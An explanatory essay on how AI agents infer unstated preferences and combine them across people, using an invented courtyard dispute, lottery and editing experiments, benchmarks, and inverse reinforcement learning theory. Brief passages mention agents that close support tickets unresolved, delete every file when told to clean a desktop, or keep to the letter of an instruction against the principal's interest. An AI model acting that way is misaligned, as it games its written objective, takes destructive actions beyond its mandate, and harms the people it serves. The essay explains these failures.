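# How AI agents infer unstated personal preferences, and how those preferences can be combined across people

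## The problem and the concepts it needs

An AI agent is a software system, now usually built on a large language model, that acts for somebody by doing things such as booking, buying, answering messages and negotiating. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) describes such agents as systems that perceive, reason and act for human principals. A principal is the person the agent acts for. An agent needs some idea of what its principal wants, but people rarely state all of it. Preference inference means estimating the rest. When one decision applies to several people, somebody also has to combine their preferences, which economists and philosophers call preference aggregation.

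An invented example involves both inferring preferences and combining them. Ana, Ben and Chloe share a courtyard and have to decide whether to have music there in the evenings. Ben and Chloe mildly prefer music. Ana wants quiet on Fridays, when she keeps a religious observance that she has never mentioned to them. Each has an AI agent, and they have left it to the agents to agree on a rule. Ana told her agent only that it should sort out the courtyard with the neighbours and that she doesn't mind either way on most evenings.

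Ana is the principal of her own agent only. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave, reserves the word "principal" for those whose instructions the AI should weigh and for whom it acts. It distinguishes principals from third parties, whose interests the AI should still take into account. Ben and Chloe are third parties for Ana's agent.

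### Why a preference goes unstated

A latent preference is an unstated preference that guides, or would guide, a person's choices. People leave preferences unstated for at least four reasons, and an agent needs to handle each one differently.

People often leave a preference unstated because they did not think to mention it. Someone who sends a friend out for milk does not add that the carton should be unopened. Askell and colleagues call such wishes background desiderata, standards that a person might not mention even when asked to spell out their goals. Their example is a programmer who would not want the AI to switch to another programming language. The agent should infer these wishes from the context, past behaviour, or what nearly everybody wants, since asking about every one would be a nuisance. When the context leaves the matter open, the agent can ask one short question. *AcCoRD*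 (2026), a test of shopping and travel agents, gives the example of a customer for running shoes who may not give a size until the agent asks.

A person can also have a firm preference without being able to put it into words. Someone trying on glasses may reject six pairs in a minute and be unable to say what was wrong with them. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote of tacit knowledge, and *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) takes from later work by Harry Collins the idea that we acquire such knowledge in two ways, through physical experience and by taking part in social life. A liking for a certain firmness of mattress would come from the first, and a sense of how loud is too loud among neighbours from the second. When a preference is hard to describe, asking "this pair or that pair?" works better than asking "what do you want?" because the person can answer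 by choosing. According to *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), difficulty putting wishes into text may also have hindered people who wrote instructions for an AI that chose lotteries for them.

Other preferences have not formed yet. A runner who has never heard of carbon-fibre plates has no view on them until an agent shows her a shoe that has one, and she may then find that she wants it. *AcCoRD* classes this as a triggered preference, which no direct question can bring out, since the runner has nothing to report. Her case is easy to confuse with that of the person trying on glasses, but a distinction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) helps to separate them. Some gaps in a person's preferences close in exactly one way once she reflects or learns more, so there was something to discover. Other gaps could close in several ways, and nothing about the person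 settles which. Some never close, because she cannot weigh the considerations on a common scale, as in the entry's example of a choice between the death of a friend and the deaths of two acquaintances. An agent that reports a definite preference when the gap could still close in several ways has made that preference up. It needs to judge instead whether to show her more, wait, or pick something she can undo.

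Finally, the person may not want the preference known. A guest at a work dinner turns down the wine because she is pregnant and has not told her colleagues. She knows what she wants and could easily say it. An agent that orders for her needs discretion, which here means getting her a soft drink without revealing why. If she has told only her agent about the pregnancy, its duty is fairly clear. But if she has told no one, an agent that works it out from her shopping has already learned something she may not have wanted it to know.

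Ana's wish for quiet is hard to classify, because she may be keeping her observance private on purpose, or it may never have come up. Suppose her agent has only her calendar, which shows no Friday evening appointments in three years. The calendar would look the same in either case. Telling the neighbours would relieve everyone if the subject had never come up, but it would be a breach of confidence if she has been keeping it private.

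### Preference, ranking, utility and intensity

Philosophers and economists use "preference" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation. It is subjective because it belongs to somebody. Ana can prefer quiet to noise without claiming that quiet is better for the whole courtyard. It is comparative because it compares one thing with another, so "Ana likes quiet" does not express a preference.

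Three possible rules for Friday are quiet all evening (Q), music until eight (E), and music all evening (M). Q ≻ M means that a person prefers Q to M, and Q ~ M means that she is indifferent between them. A ranking orders all the options, with ties where she is indifferent. She can have a ranking only if her preferences are complete (given any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent) and transitive (if she finds Q at least as good as E, and E at least as good as M, then she finds Q at least as good as M). Ana's ranking is Q ≻ E ≻ M, and Ben and Chloe's is M ≻ E ≻ Q.

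A utility function replaces the ranking with numbers, so that u(Q) > u(E) exactly when Q ≻ E. For Ana, the numbers could be 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 2 and 1. Any numbers in the right order represent the ranking equally well. Economists call this kind of utility ordinal because the size of the gaps between the numbers has no meaning.

But the gaps are what make the courtyard difficult, because Ana cares a great deal about Fridays and the other two hardly at all. Intensity is how much a person cares about an outcome, as opposed to where she ranks it. The usual way to measure it, which goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s, relies on gambles. Fix the ends of Ana's scale at u(Q) = 1 and u(M) = 0. Then offer her a choice between music until eight for certain and a lottery that yields quiet with probability p and music all evening otherwise.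 The lottery has an expected utility of

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p,

so the value of p at which she is indifferent is u(E). If her observance starts at seven, music until eight spoils it nearly as thoroughly as music all night, and she might be indifferent at p = 0.1. The step from E up to Q is then nine times as large for her as the step from M up to E. That is real information, which 3, 2 and 1 did not carry. (It depends on her treating gambles as the theory of expected utility requires.)

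The procedure compares Ana's gaps only with each other, not with Ben's. Ben's scale also runs from 0 to 1, but only because whoever measures it sets the ends there, and on these two scales his mild wish for music and her observance span the same distance. The claim that Ana cares more than Ben therefore needs some further basis, even though it may be obvious to anyone who knows them both. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points to an old dispute over whether utility measures a welfare that can be compared across people or merely represents each person's own ranking.

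### Values and interests

A ranking also leaves out the reasons behind it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a thin concept because it captures only that someone puts one option above another. Values, in the sense that matters for the courtyard, are the reasons a person would give for her preferences. Ana could rank quiet above music on a Friday because of her observance, a migraine, or a sleeping baby. All three reasons give the same ranking that Friday, but they can imply different preferences in other situations. The observance may extend to certain holidays but not to Tuesdays, the baby needs quiet every night, and a migraine makes the lights matter as much as the noise. An agent that has stored only the ranking cannot tell which new cases it covers.

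Preferences also depend on which options a person thinks she has. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) uses this to distinguish them from values, which are supposed to be what people really care about. If Ben and Chloe offered to listen on headphones, Ana might no longer have a preference about their Friday music in the courtyard, but her underlying value would be the same.

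Several values usually bear on one choice. Ana may like Ben's records and also want to stay on good terms with both neighbours. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a human decision in three steps. The person first evaluates the options under each of her values separately. She then commensurates, which means putting the values on one scale so that she can trade them off against each other, and finally she decides. Using a utility function assumes that commensuration always succeeds. They think it sometimes fails, leaving the person with a gap in her preferences, which is different from being indifferent.

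A person's interests are what is good for them, which may not be what they prefer. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) asks whether an agent should do what its principal intends or what is good for the principal, and treats instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values as distinct targets for a designer. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists several reasons why preferences and interests can differ: preferences may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive. Adaptive preferences are those that people adjust to what they believe they can get. Ana may "prefer" to spend Fridays indoors with the windows shut because she assumes that nobody would turn the music down for her. People can also prefer things that don't benefit them. Ben, once he knew, might want quiet on Fridays purely for Ana's sake.

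An agent could try to serve the preferences its principal would have after careful thought. The philosopher Richard Arneson defined these as the preferences a person would have after thorough deliberation, with full pertinent information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there seems to be no easy way to work out these idealised preferences from someone's actual preferences and circumstances. Anyone who fills the gap with their own judgment risks paternalism. Political theorists distinguish between a delegate, who follows the view the principal expresses, and a trustee, who uses their own judgment about the principal's interests.

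### Failing without a motive

Economists have long studied delegation as the principal–agent problem. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) starts from Michael Jensen and William Meckling's 1976 definition, in which a principal engages an agent to perform a service and gives the agent some authority to decide. Whenever their interests or information differ, costs arise. The principal pays to monitor the agent, the agent pays to give assurances of good conduct (bonding), and some loss remains because the agent's decisions still differ from those the principal would have made. In the textbook case, the problem comes from the agent's own wants, such as an employee's desire for leisure or a manager's desire for perks and a larger department.

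An AI agent may have no such wants. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) says that most present-day AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda. Whether this holds for every system is a separate dispute, but an agent without aims of its own can still fail its principal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a specification gap, in which the principal cannot write the objective down completely and the agent optimises the written version. For example, an agent told to resolve support tickets quickly closes them unresolved. The paper also describes an information gap, in which the agent acts on sources that the principal never sees and would have rejected. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) adds incomplete context and stale memory to these problems. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a published account of how its models should behave, gives the everyday example of an assistant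 that is asked to clean up the user's desktop and deletes all the files.

Writing longer instructions helps only up to a point. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare an AI's objective to a contract. The ideal contract would fix the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world, and lawyers and economists have long held that people routinely cannot write one. Even "deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and I'll pay you $200" is silent about the hurricane that destroys the crop. Among the reasons that the two list for incomplete contracts, four run close to the reasons for unstated preferences:

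| Why people leave a contract incomplete | Why a principal leaves a preference unstated |
| --- | --- |
| They cannot think of every circumstance | She did not think to say it |
| They cannot describe the circumstance or action unambiguously | She cannot formulate it |
| They expect new information and plan to renegotiate | She has not yet formed it |
| One party would lose by revealing what it knows | She does not want it known |

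The comparison is inexact in some respects. A contracting party who hides something is usually protecting an advantage over the other side, but Ana may only be protecting her privacy.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that human contracts work anyway because culture and law supply the missing terms. For example, nobody expects to be paid for rotten peas. A human go-between who knew Ana's community might have noticed the word "most" in her instruction and wondered about Fridays. An AI agent has to fill such gaps using what it has learned about people in general and Ana in particular, often during the task. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* treats this as a normal part of agentic work, in which the model has to fill in details autonomously while carefully controlling side effects. Ana's agent could trade away every Friday for quiet Mondays while complying with every word of her instruction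 and gaining nothing itself.

The line between having aims and having none is less firm than this suggests. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a designer who gives an AI an objective slightly different from the human's has, in effect, created a second party. The human and the AI then each pursue their own objective, even at the other's expense, and this can happen without anyone designing the AI to be selfish.

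### Where a value can get lost

Between Ana's observance and a rule for the courtyard lie three stages, and she can lose something at each.

To infer what Ana wants, her agent can use her stated preferences (what she says she wants) and her revealed preferences (what her choices suggest, given some assumption about how she chooses). *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that adapt to individual users, describes how such an agent builds a representation of the user's preferences from past interactions, feedback and explicit input. The agent consults this representation, the profile, when it picks an action, so the same request can lead to different actions for different people. If Ana's profile reads "prefers quiet evenings", it is roughly right about her and many other people, but it omits the one day on which she differs from them. It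 lacks individual fidelity, the degree to which a profile predicts how one person differs from the average.

Even if the agent gets this right, it still has to decide what to tell the other agents. It could say "Ana would rather have less noise on some evenings", which protects her privacy but makes her wish sound about as important as Ben's. Saying "Ana keeps a religious observance on Fridays" would probably carry more weight with Ben and Chloe, but it would reveal something she has never chosen to tell them. People sometimes leave information out deliberately when they express a preference, and the agent may be right to leave it out too.

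The last concept is an aggregation rule, which is any procedure that turns several people's preferences into one collective choice or ranking. Under a majority vote between Q and M, the courtyard gets music by two to one, even if every agent has understood its principal perfectly and spoken candidly, because the vote records only which option each person prefers, not how strongly. A rule with points or payments would let Ana express how much she cares, but only if she states what her observance is worth in points or money, and she may think it can't be valued that way.

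Distinctiveness is how much of the difference between people's values survives all three stages. The stages also depend on one another. No voting rule can take into account a Friday that Ana's agent never noticed. Ben and Chloe only mildly want music, so they might have voted for quiet if anyone had told them why it mattered.

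## Inferring preferences from choices and traces

When a principal has not said what she wants, her agent can try to work it out from what she does. The usual method starts with a list of utility functions she might have and an assumption about how someone with each of them would choose. The agent then checks which functions fit her past choices and uses those functions to predict her next choice.

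### From a choice to a probability

Suppose that Ana, before she moved to the courtyard, chose between two flats that differed only in that one was quieter and cost one unit more, where a unit might be €100 a month. Let w be the weight she puts on quiet, in the same units as the rent. Her utility is w − 1 for the quieter flat and 0 for the other. Her agent considers two candidate values of w. If w = 2, quiet is worth twice the extra rent to her, and if w = 0.5, it is worth half. The agent has no evidence yet, so it gives each candidate a probability of 0.5.

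If Ana always picked the option with the higher utility, one choice would settle the matter. But people misread listings and get tired, so the model needs room for error. A common way to provide it is the logit formula, under which she picks option a with probability

P(a) = exp(β·u(a)) / Σ exp(β·u(b)),

where the sum runs over every option b that she could have picked, including a. The number β measures how reliably she picks what she prefers. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she picks the better option almost every time. With two options, the formula reduces to 1 / (1 + exp(−β·d)), where d is the utility of one option minus the utility of the other. Take β = 1. If w = 2, then d = 1 and Ana takes the quieter flat with probability 0.73. If w = 0.5, then d = −0.5 and the probability is 0.38.

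She takes the quieter flat. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each candidate by the probability of her choice under that candidate, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

P(w = 2 | quieter flat) = (0.5 × 0.73) / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.38) = 0.66.

If she later makes a second choice of the same kind, 0.66 replaces 0.5 as the starting probability, and the updated probability rises to 0.79. The agent can then predict a third choice without deciding which candidate is right. It averages the two candidates' predictions, weighted by their probabilities, so the chance that she takes the quieter flat again is 0.79 × 0.73 + 0.21 × 0.38, or 0.66. Before the agent had seen any of her choices, that chance was 0.55.

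The result of this calculation depends on β, which the agent has assumed. With β = 5, a single choice of the quieter flat would have raised the probability of w = 2 to 0.93 instead of 0.66. Ana's choices can't fully determine β, because doubling it and halving all her utilities leaves every probability the same. The agent therefore can't distinguish a strong preference that she pursues carelessly from a weak one that she pursues with care.

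The other is that Bayes' rule only compares the candidates on the list, and neither of these two includes Fridays. The agent could watch Ana choose a hundred flats, become almost certain that w = 2, and still not learn that one evening of the week matters far more to her than the others. Someone has to add "quiet on Fridays" to the list before any evidence can favour it. Language models help most here, because they can generate candidates in ordinary words.

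### Choices against written instructions

In the lottery experiment reported in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Keaton Ellis and Wanying Huang tested whether an AI agent learns more from a person's choices or from her instructions. The subjects, 267 US adults, first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. Each subject then had at least a minute to write a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose lotteries for them, with their 13 choices still on view. They then made 13 new choices, without knowing that the researchers would use these to score the agents. One agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, saw only the subject's first 13 choices, and another saw only the prompt. Subjects had a reason to take care because an agent's decision could determine their bonus.

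The agent that saw the choices predicted 74% of the new ones, against 71% for the agent that saw the prompt. The difference is small but statistically clear (p < 0.001). Ellis and Huang also varied what the agent knew:

| What the agent had to go on | New choices predicted |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing about the subject | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The subject's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the subject's 13 choices | 73% |
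| All 13 choices | 74% |

Two choices were enough to match the prompt on average when they came from the harder pairs or from a set designed to detect departures from expected utility theory. The agent learned little about the individual from the easy pairs, where nearly everyone chose the same lottery because it was plainly better or had a much higher average payout.

Ellis and Huang also ran a version of the calculation from the flat example. They fitted an expected utility model with logit errors to each subject's 13 choices, using one number for how much the subject disliked risk. It predicted 75% of the new choices, statistically indistinguishable from the language model's 74%. For lotteries, the language model learned from choices about as well as a standard formula. The formula works only because economists already know which few features of a lottery matter, and nobody has an equivalent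 formula for courtyards.

Claude's prompts help explain the three-point gap. Claude had the same information and instructions as the subjects, and agents using its prompts did about as well as agents that saw the subjects' choices. So a prompt can convey the information in those choices, but the subjects had trouble writing one that did. Lack of effort may be part of the reason, since their prompts averaged 239 characters and Claude's averaged 1,546. The result also depends on which model writes the prompts. When the researchers repeated the exercise with GPT-5.4, agents using GPT's prompts reached only 71%, while GPT agents using Claude's prompts reached 74%.

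Individual results varied widely around the averages. Choices gave better predictions for 46% of subjects and prompts for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Choices had the largest advantage among people who often broke the rules of expected utility. For example, someone may prefer a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so no utility function can produce both answers. Each extra pattern of this kind lowered the accuracy of the prompt-based agent by about 4 points and that of the choice-based agent by about 2.6. For subjects who showed no such pattern, the two agents were equally accurate.

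People were also bad at telling which agent would serve them better. Ellis and Huang asked each subject to hand the decisions to one of the two. Excluding ties, 56% picked the more accurate agent, which is not significantly better than chance. Most picked the agent they believed was better, but their beliefs were often wrong. An agent with both sources might therefore do better to test each on a few choices it has set aside than to ask its principal which to trust.

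The three-point gap is larger than it looks in one respect. Agents that knew nothing about the subject already scored 65%, so the prompt added six points and the choices added nine. But the gap may not generalise far beyond lotteries, because the setting favoured choices. A few numbers describe a lottery completely, and the new problems closely resembled the old ones. Two of them were the old ones with the stakes multiplied by ten. Attitudes to risk are also unusually hard to put into words. By contrast, anyone can state a nut allergy in four words, but an agent might need months of restaurant orders to suspect it. Ana's preference about Fridays is more like the allergy. If she were willing to write it down, an agent would learn more from that sentence than from three years of her calendar.

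Another limit of the score is that it counts an agent as right when it does what the subject did, even if the subject would call that choice a mistake. If a prompt describes how someone wants to choose rather than how she does choose, the agent loses points for following it. Ellis and Huang say the two may diverge because of present bias (giving too much weight to the immediate) or the wish to look good, which makes it unclear which the agent should match.

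### Edits, household routines and tool calls

In practice, an agent has traces of its user's ordinary activity rather than choices between 13 pairs of options, and several groups have tested whether language models can infer preferences from those traces.

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, started from the corrections people make to drafts. They called the general framework PRELUDE and their method CIPHER. It works as follows:

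1. The agent drafts a text, and the user edits it.
2. If the edits are more than minimal, a language model writes a short description of a preference that would explain them, such as "bullet points, brief".
3. The agent stores that description along with a numerical summary of the document it was working on.
4. When a new document arrives, the agent looks up the descriptions attached to the most similar earlier documents, merges them, and drafts accordingly.

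Unlike in the flat example, the candidates here are sentences, and the language model both generates them and evaluates which one fits, without explicit probabilities.

Over 200 rounds, CIPHER reduced the user's editing by 31% for document summaries and 73% for emails, compared with an agent that learned nothing. GPT-4 played the user and held a different preference for each kind of document. For example, a news story had to suit young children, and an encyclopedia page had to become bullet points. Agents that learned one preference for everything did worse at summarising than the agent that learned nothing. An agent whose profile of Ana reads "prefers quiet evenings" would make a similar mistake by applying one preference to every situation.

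Fewer edits did not always mean better understanding. For emails, the version of CIPHER that needed the fewest edits was also the worst of the four versions at identifying the preference behind them. It picked the right preference out of four about 36% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Gao and colleagues also included a few people, but gave them written instructions stating which preference to follow when editing. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can recover a style that somebody has written down, which is easier than recovering one that nobody has put into words.

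Preferences are harder to infer from household routines, because most of what a person does around the house has nothing to do with the preference in question. *Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) introduces a test called Preference-based Planning, built around 290 preferences in simulated homes, shops and offices. An agent sees three episodes of someone's behaviour, with no labels indicating what to look for. It then receives a vague instruction in a new room, such as "prepare an apple", and has to plan the steps the way that person would want. The main experiments covered preferences about where things go (eggs in the fridge or the pantry) and the order of tasks (wiping a surface before putting anything on it).

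The researchers tested planning separately from inference by telling the agent the person's preference. The best models then planned almost perfectly for preferences about where things go. GPT-5.5's plans differed from the correct one by an average of 0.14 steps, in tasks of about 16 steps. The difference was about 6 steps when the model had to infer the preference and plan in one go, and about 2.4 when it first wrote down the preference it had inferred. Much of that improvement came just from prompting the model to think about preferences. Almost every plan carried out the literal instruction, so the errors concerned what the particular person wanted.

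Without the three episodes, GPT-5.5 still named the right preference about where things go in 82% of cases, compared with 92% when it had them. It was mostly relying on what people in general do. For the order of tasks, its accuracy fell from 78% with the episodes to 19% without them. A high score can therefore come largely from knowing what people generally prefer, and only the improvement from the episodes measures how much the agent learned about the particular person. GPT-5.5 also had an advantage over a robot in a real kitchen, because it read an exact log of every action. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had to watch video, scored 58% overall with the episodes and 23% without. The people in the videos were also simulated, and the agent received the relevant episodes and did not have to search years of recordings for them.

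The third kind of trail is the agent's own record of what it has booked, ordered and switched on. *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (Yoon, Kim and Kim, 2026) uses this record to separate two abilities that people often treat as one, looking up a preference the record already contains and applying what the agent has learned to something the record has never covered. In the paper's example, a user books a cheap restaurant, visits a free attraction and rents a compact car. When the user asks for a flight, the agent should choose economy, although this user has never booked a flight.

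The MPT benchmark has 4,695 requests attached to 459 histories of past conversations and bookings. Each request leaves out a detail that depends on the user's taste. For Recall requests, the right detail appears repeatedly in the history. For Induction requests, it appears once, so the agent has to look for other signs that it wasn't a one-off. For Transfer requests, it never appears. The table gives average F1 scores across five language models on requests with no other clues. F1 penalises both wrong and missing details, and a perfect score is 100.

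| What the agent consults | Recall | Induction | Transfer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The whole history | 49 | 39 | 18 |
| Passages that resemble the request | 31 | 30 | 15 |
| Organised notes on past sessions (A-MEM) | 64 | 56 | 13 |
| A tested description of the preference (PREFINE) | 78 | 72 | 32 |

Keeping better notes helped a great deal with Recall and slightly hurt Transfer. PREFINE, the method that Yoon and colleagues propose, stores a description of the user's taste instead of a record of events. After each session, a language model drafts a description, and a second step checks it against everything the user has done so far and sends it back for revision if the evidence doesn't support it. On three of the models, five rounds of revision scored 13 overall without this check and 58 with it.

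Even so, 32 out of 100 is a poor result for the ability that Ana most needs. Her agent may know that she takes no calls on Friday evenings, but to protect her in the courtyard, it has to recognize that this is relevant to music, which is an example of Transfer. Finding the preference does not seem to be the only difficulty, since PREFINE's descriptions included at least one correct preference in 83% of the histories, although this test was lenient because a third of the histories contained more than one. In the household experiments, models that knew the preference had little trouble acting on it, but there the agent had to follow the same rule in a different room. In MPT, it has to notice that a liking for cheap restaurants is relevant to seats on a plane.

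MPT's users are also simpler than real ones. The researchers assembled many of them from separate conversations in older datasets, and covered just five preferences, such as low cost and saving energy. They assigned a preference to a user if more of the user's bookings supported it than went against it. A real person who books a cheap restaurant, visits a free attraction and rents a compact car may be careful with money. But she may instead have made those choices because she dislikes long meals, loves parks and has a narrow driveway, and she may be willing to pay for business class when she flies.

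### Many rewards for one behaviour

This difficulty long predates language models. In reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward function, which gives a number for each action in each situation, and a program learns a policy (a rule for what to do in every situation) that earns as much reward as possible over time. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied the reverse problem of recovering the reward function from an observed policy. They began by describing all the reward functions that would make a given policy the best one, and there are many.

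The set of rewards that could explain a person's behaviour always includes a reward of zero for everything. Someone who cares about nothing can't do better by acting differently, so whatever she does is optimal. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), point out that excluding this case has a drawback. A person who really is indifferent might happen to act as if she cared, so no method can always recognise indifference without sometimes attributing it to people who do care. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts* (2019), Ng and Russell's remedy was to prefer rewards under which the observed behaviour does much better than the alternatives.

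The logit model usually rules out the zero reward, because someone who cared about nothing would choose at random. The other ambiguities remain when choices have later consequences. Ana may value the quieter flat for itself, or only for the quiet evenings it gives her. As long as the flat always brings quiet evenings, both rewards lead to the same decision. Then a bar opens downstairs, and her agent has to decide whether to renew the lease. It should renew if she values the flat itself, but look elsewhere if she values the evenings.

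There is an exact formula for how much freedom remains. Write π(a|s) for the probability that a person takes action a in situation s, and γ for her discount factor, the amount by which she marks down a reward that comes one step later. Now choose any function ν that assigns a number to each situation at each time, so long as it is zero at the end. For people who follow the logit rule with β = 1 over a sequence of choices, *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the reward

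r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + ν(s) − γ·E[ν(s′)],

where s′ is the next situation and E stands for the average over what might happen. Every choice of ν gives a reward that produces exactly the same behaviour, because whatever the formula adds in one situation it subtracts, suitably discounted, one step earlier. If there is only one choice to make, nothing comes next and ν adds the same constant to every option. That is harmless. In the flat example, log 0.73 − log 0.27 is about 1, which is the difference in utility that the agent started from. With longer sequences, ν can move value between the flat and the evenings without any change in what Ana does.

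A longer record of the same behaviour won't help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), constructed an example in which a learner that knows the person's policy perfectly finds a reward that reproduces the behaviour almost exactly but is still wrong. Seeing the same person in sufficiently different circumstances, such as the flat with a bar underneath, does help. Seeing her with two different degrees of patience would also work, since that changes how much the later evenings count, but it is hard to arrange. Two sets of circumstances may still be too few. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that, unless a certain condition holds, some of the rewards that fit two environments lead to worse decisions in a third.

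Researchers have mostly responded in one of two ways. Many methods keep a probability for each possible reward, as Ana's agent did with w, and some use these probabilities to choose what to ask about next (*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). Others add assumptions until only one reward is left (*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, 2022). Keeping several candidates seems safer for an agent like Ana's, because if the flat and the evenings are both still possible, it has reason to find out more before it renews the lease.

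### When the person makes mistakes

So far, Ana's choices have reflected her preferences apart from random slips, which average out over many choices. Systematic errors don't average out. Suppose she views flats only on Sunday mornings, when even the noisy street is silent, and so turns down five quieter flats in a row as a waste of money. Under the logit model with β = 1, each refusal multiplies the odds in favour of w = 2 by 0.43. After five refusals, the agent has become more confident in a false conclusion, putting the probability that she cares a lot about quiet at only 1.5%.

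Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an observer cannot infer both a person's errors and her preferences from her behaviour alone. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is her reward function and p is her "planner", which turns a reward function into behaviour and so contains all her skill, habits and biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). Even an observer that knows what she would do in every possible situation cannot tell from that alone how much of her behaviour comes from p and how much from R.

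At least three kinds of planner and reward function pairs always fit the observed choices. Ana may love quiet and be good at getting it. She may hate quiet and be perfectly anti-rational, so that she always picks the option she likes least. Or she may not care, and have a planner that takes the quieter flat whatever her reward function is. All three pairs lead her to choose the same flat. Changing the sign of both β and the utilities in the logit formula produces the anti-rational case. The formula depends only on their product, so the probability of choosing the quieter flat is still 0.73, and observing more of her choices between flats can't change the odds between the first two explanations. The flat example excluded the anti-rational case because it assumed β was positive.

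The anti-rational Ana seems contrived, but a preference for simplicity can't rule out her or the indifferent Ana. Scientists use this preference to choose between theories that fit the data equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A program can compute Ana's behaviour from any pair that fits by running the planner on the reward, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The indifferent Ana is just that behaviour plus a short instruction to produce it regardless of the reward, which makes her about as simple as any explanation can be. The anti-rational Ana takes only two more minus signs to describe than the true one.

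Armstrong and Mindermann also make a stronger conjecture, that the true pair is much more complicated than the indifferent one, so a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answer. They support it by pointing out how much detail a correct account of human error needs. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The comparison of lengths also depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the true pair takes a single character. They assume a "reasonable" language and admit that nobody has settled what that is. The point about minus signs needs a weaker assumption about the language, because any sensible language can change a sign with little extra code.

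An agent that only imitates Ana doesn't need to know which of the three Anas it works for. They behave identically, so it can predict her next choice either way, as the agents in the lottery experiment did. The difference matters when the agent has to do something other than copy her. If it notices that she views flats only on Sundays, it has to decide whether she is making a mistake she would want it to correct or doesn't mind noise, and her behaviour fits both explanations.

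### What narrows the set

People constantly infer what others want, and they often agree. For example, when someone pushes a door marked "pull", observers don't conclude that she enjoys pushing. The theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, and suggest that an agent given a few modest ones might learn the rest from data.

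One such assumption is that β is positive, meaning that people tend to choose what they want. Others concern particular errors. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Owain Evans and colleagues, who assumed that people may plan only a short way ahead or give too much weight to the present, and then inferred the biases and preferences together. Ana's agent could similarly add a candidate in which she cares about quiet but judges a street by how it sounds on a Sunday. Her refusals would then count for very little, and a complaint about noise in her first week in the new flat would count for a lot.

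Several kinds of evidence can reveal more about Ana's preferences than one kind, because explanations that fit her choices equally well may imply different things about her messages, her complaints or how quickly she decides. But each kind requires its own assumption. If Ana is anti-rational and gets everything backwards, she will also tell her friends that she loves quiet. Her statements help only if people mostly mean what they say, and her complaints help only if people complain about what they dislike. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest also looking at how someone reaches a decision. In their example, Alice is playing poker with Bob and chooses to stay in the hand. She may want his money, or she may want to flatter him by losing. If she is working out the odds from her cards, she wants the money. If she is watching his face and stays in despite being confident that he has the better hand,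 she wants him to win. But to use this evidence, an observer must already know which of Alice's thoughts are about cards and which are about Bob.

Language models appear to learn many such assumptions from text, in which people mostly pursue what they want and sometimes slip up. This is probably why anti-rational users caused no trouble in any of the experiments above. It also explains how GPT-5.5 could guess where most people keep their eggs without having watched them. But an assumption that is true of most people may be false of the principal. For example, a model might infer from Ana's three years of empty Friday evenings that she is lonely and would welcome an invitation.

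Assumptions about error can also be wrong in ways that are hard to detect. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress that every method of this kind needs a model of how preferences lead to behaviour, and that the true relationship is very complex. An agent can also influence the choices from which it infers preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann mention advertising systems that push a product at people and then conclude from the sales that people like it. If Ana's agent lists the cheap, noisy flats first and she takes one, her choice may reflect both her preferences and the order of the list. The agent needs an assumption to separate the two, and people sometimes form a preference only as they choose.

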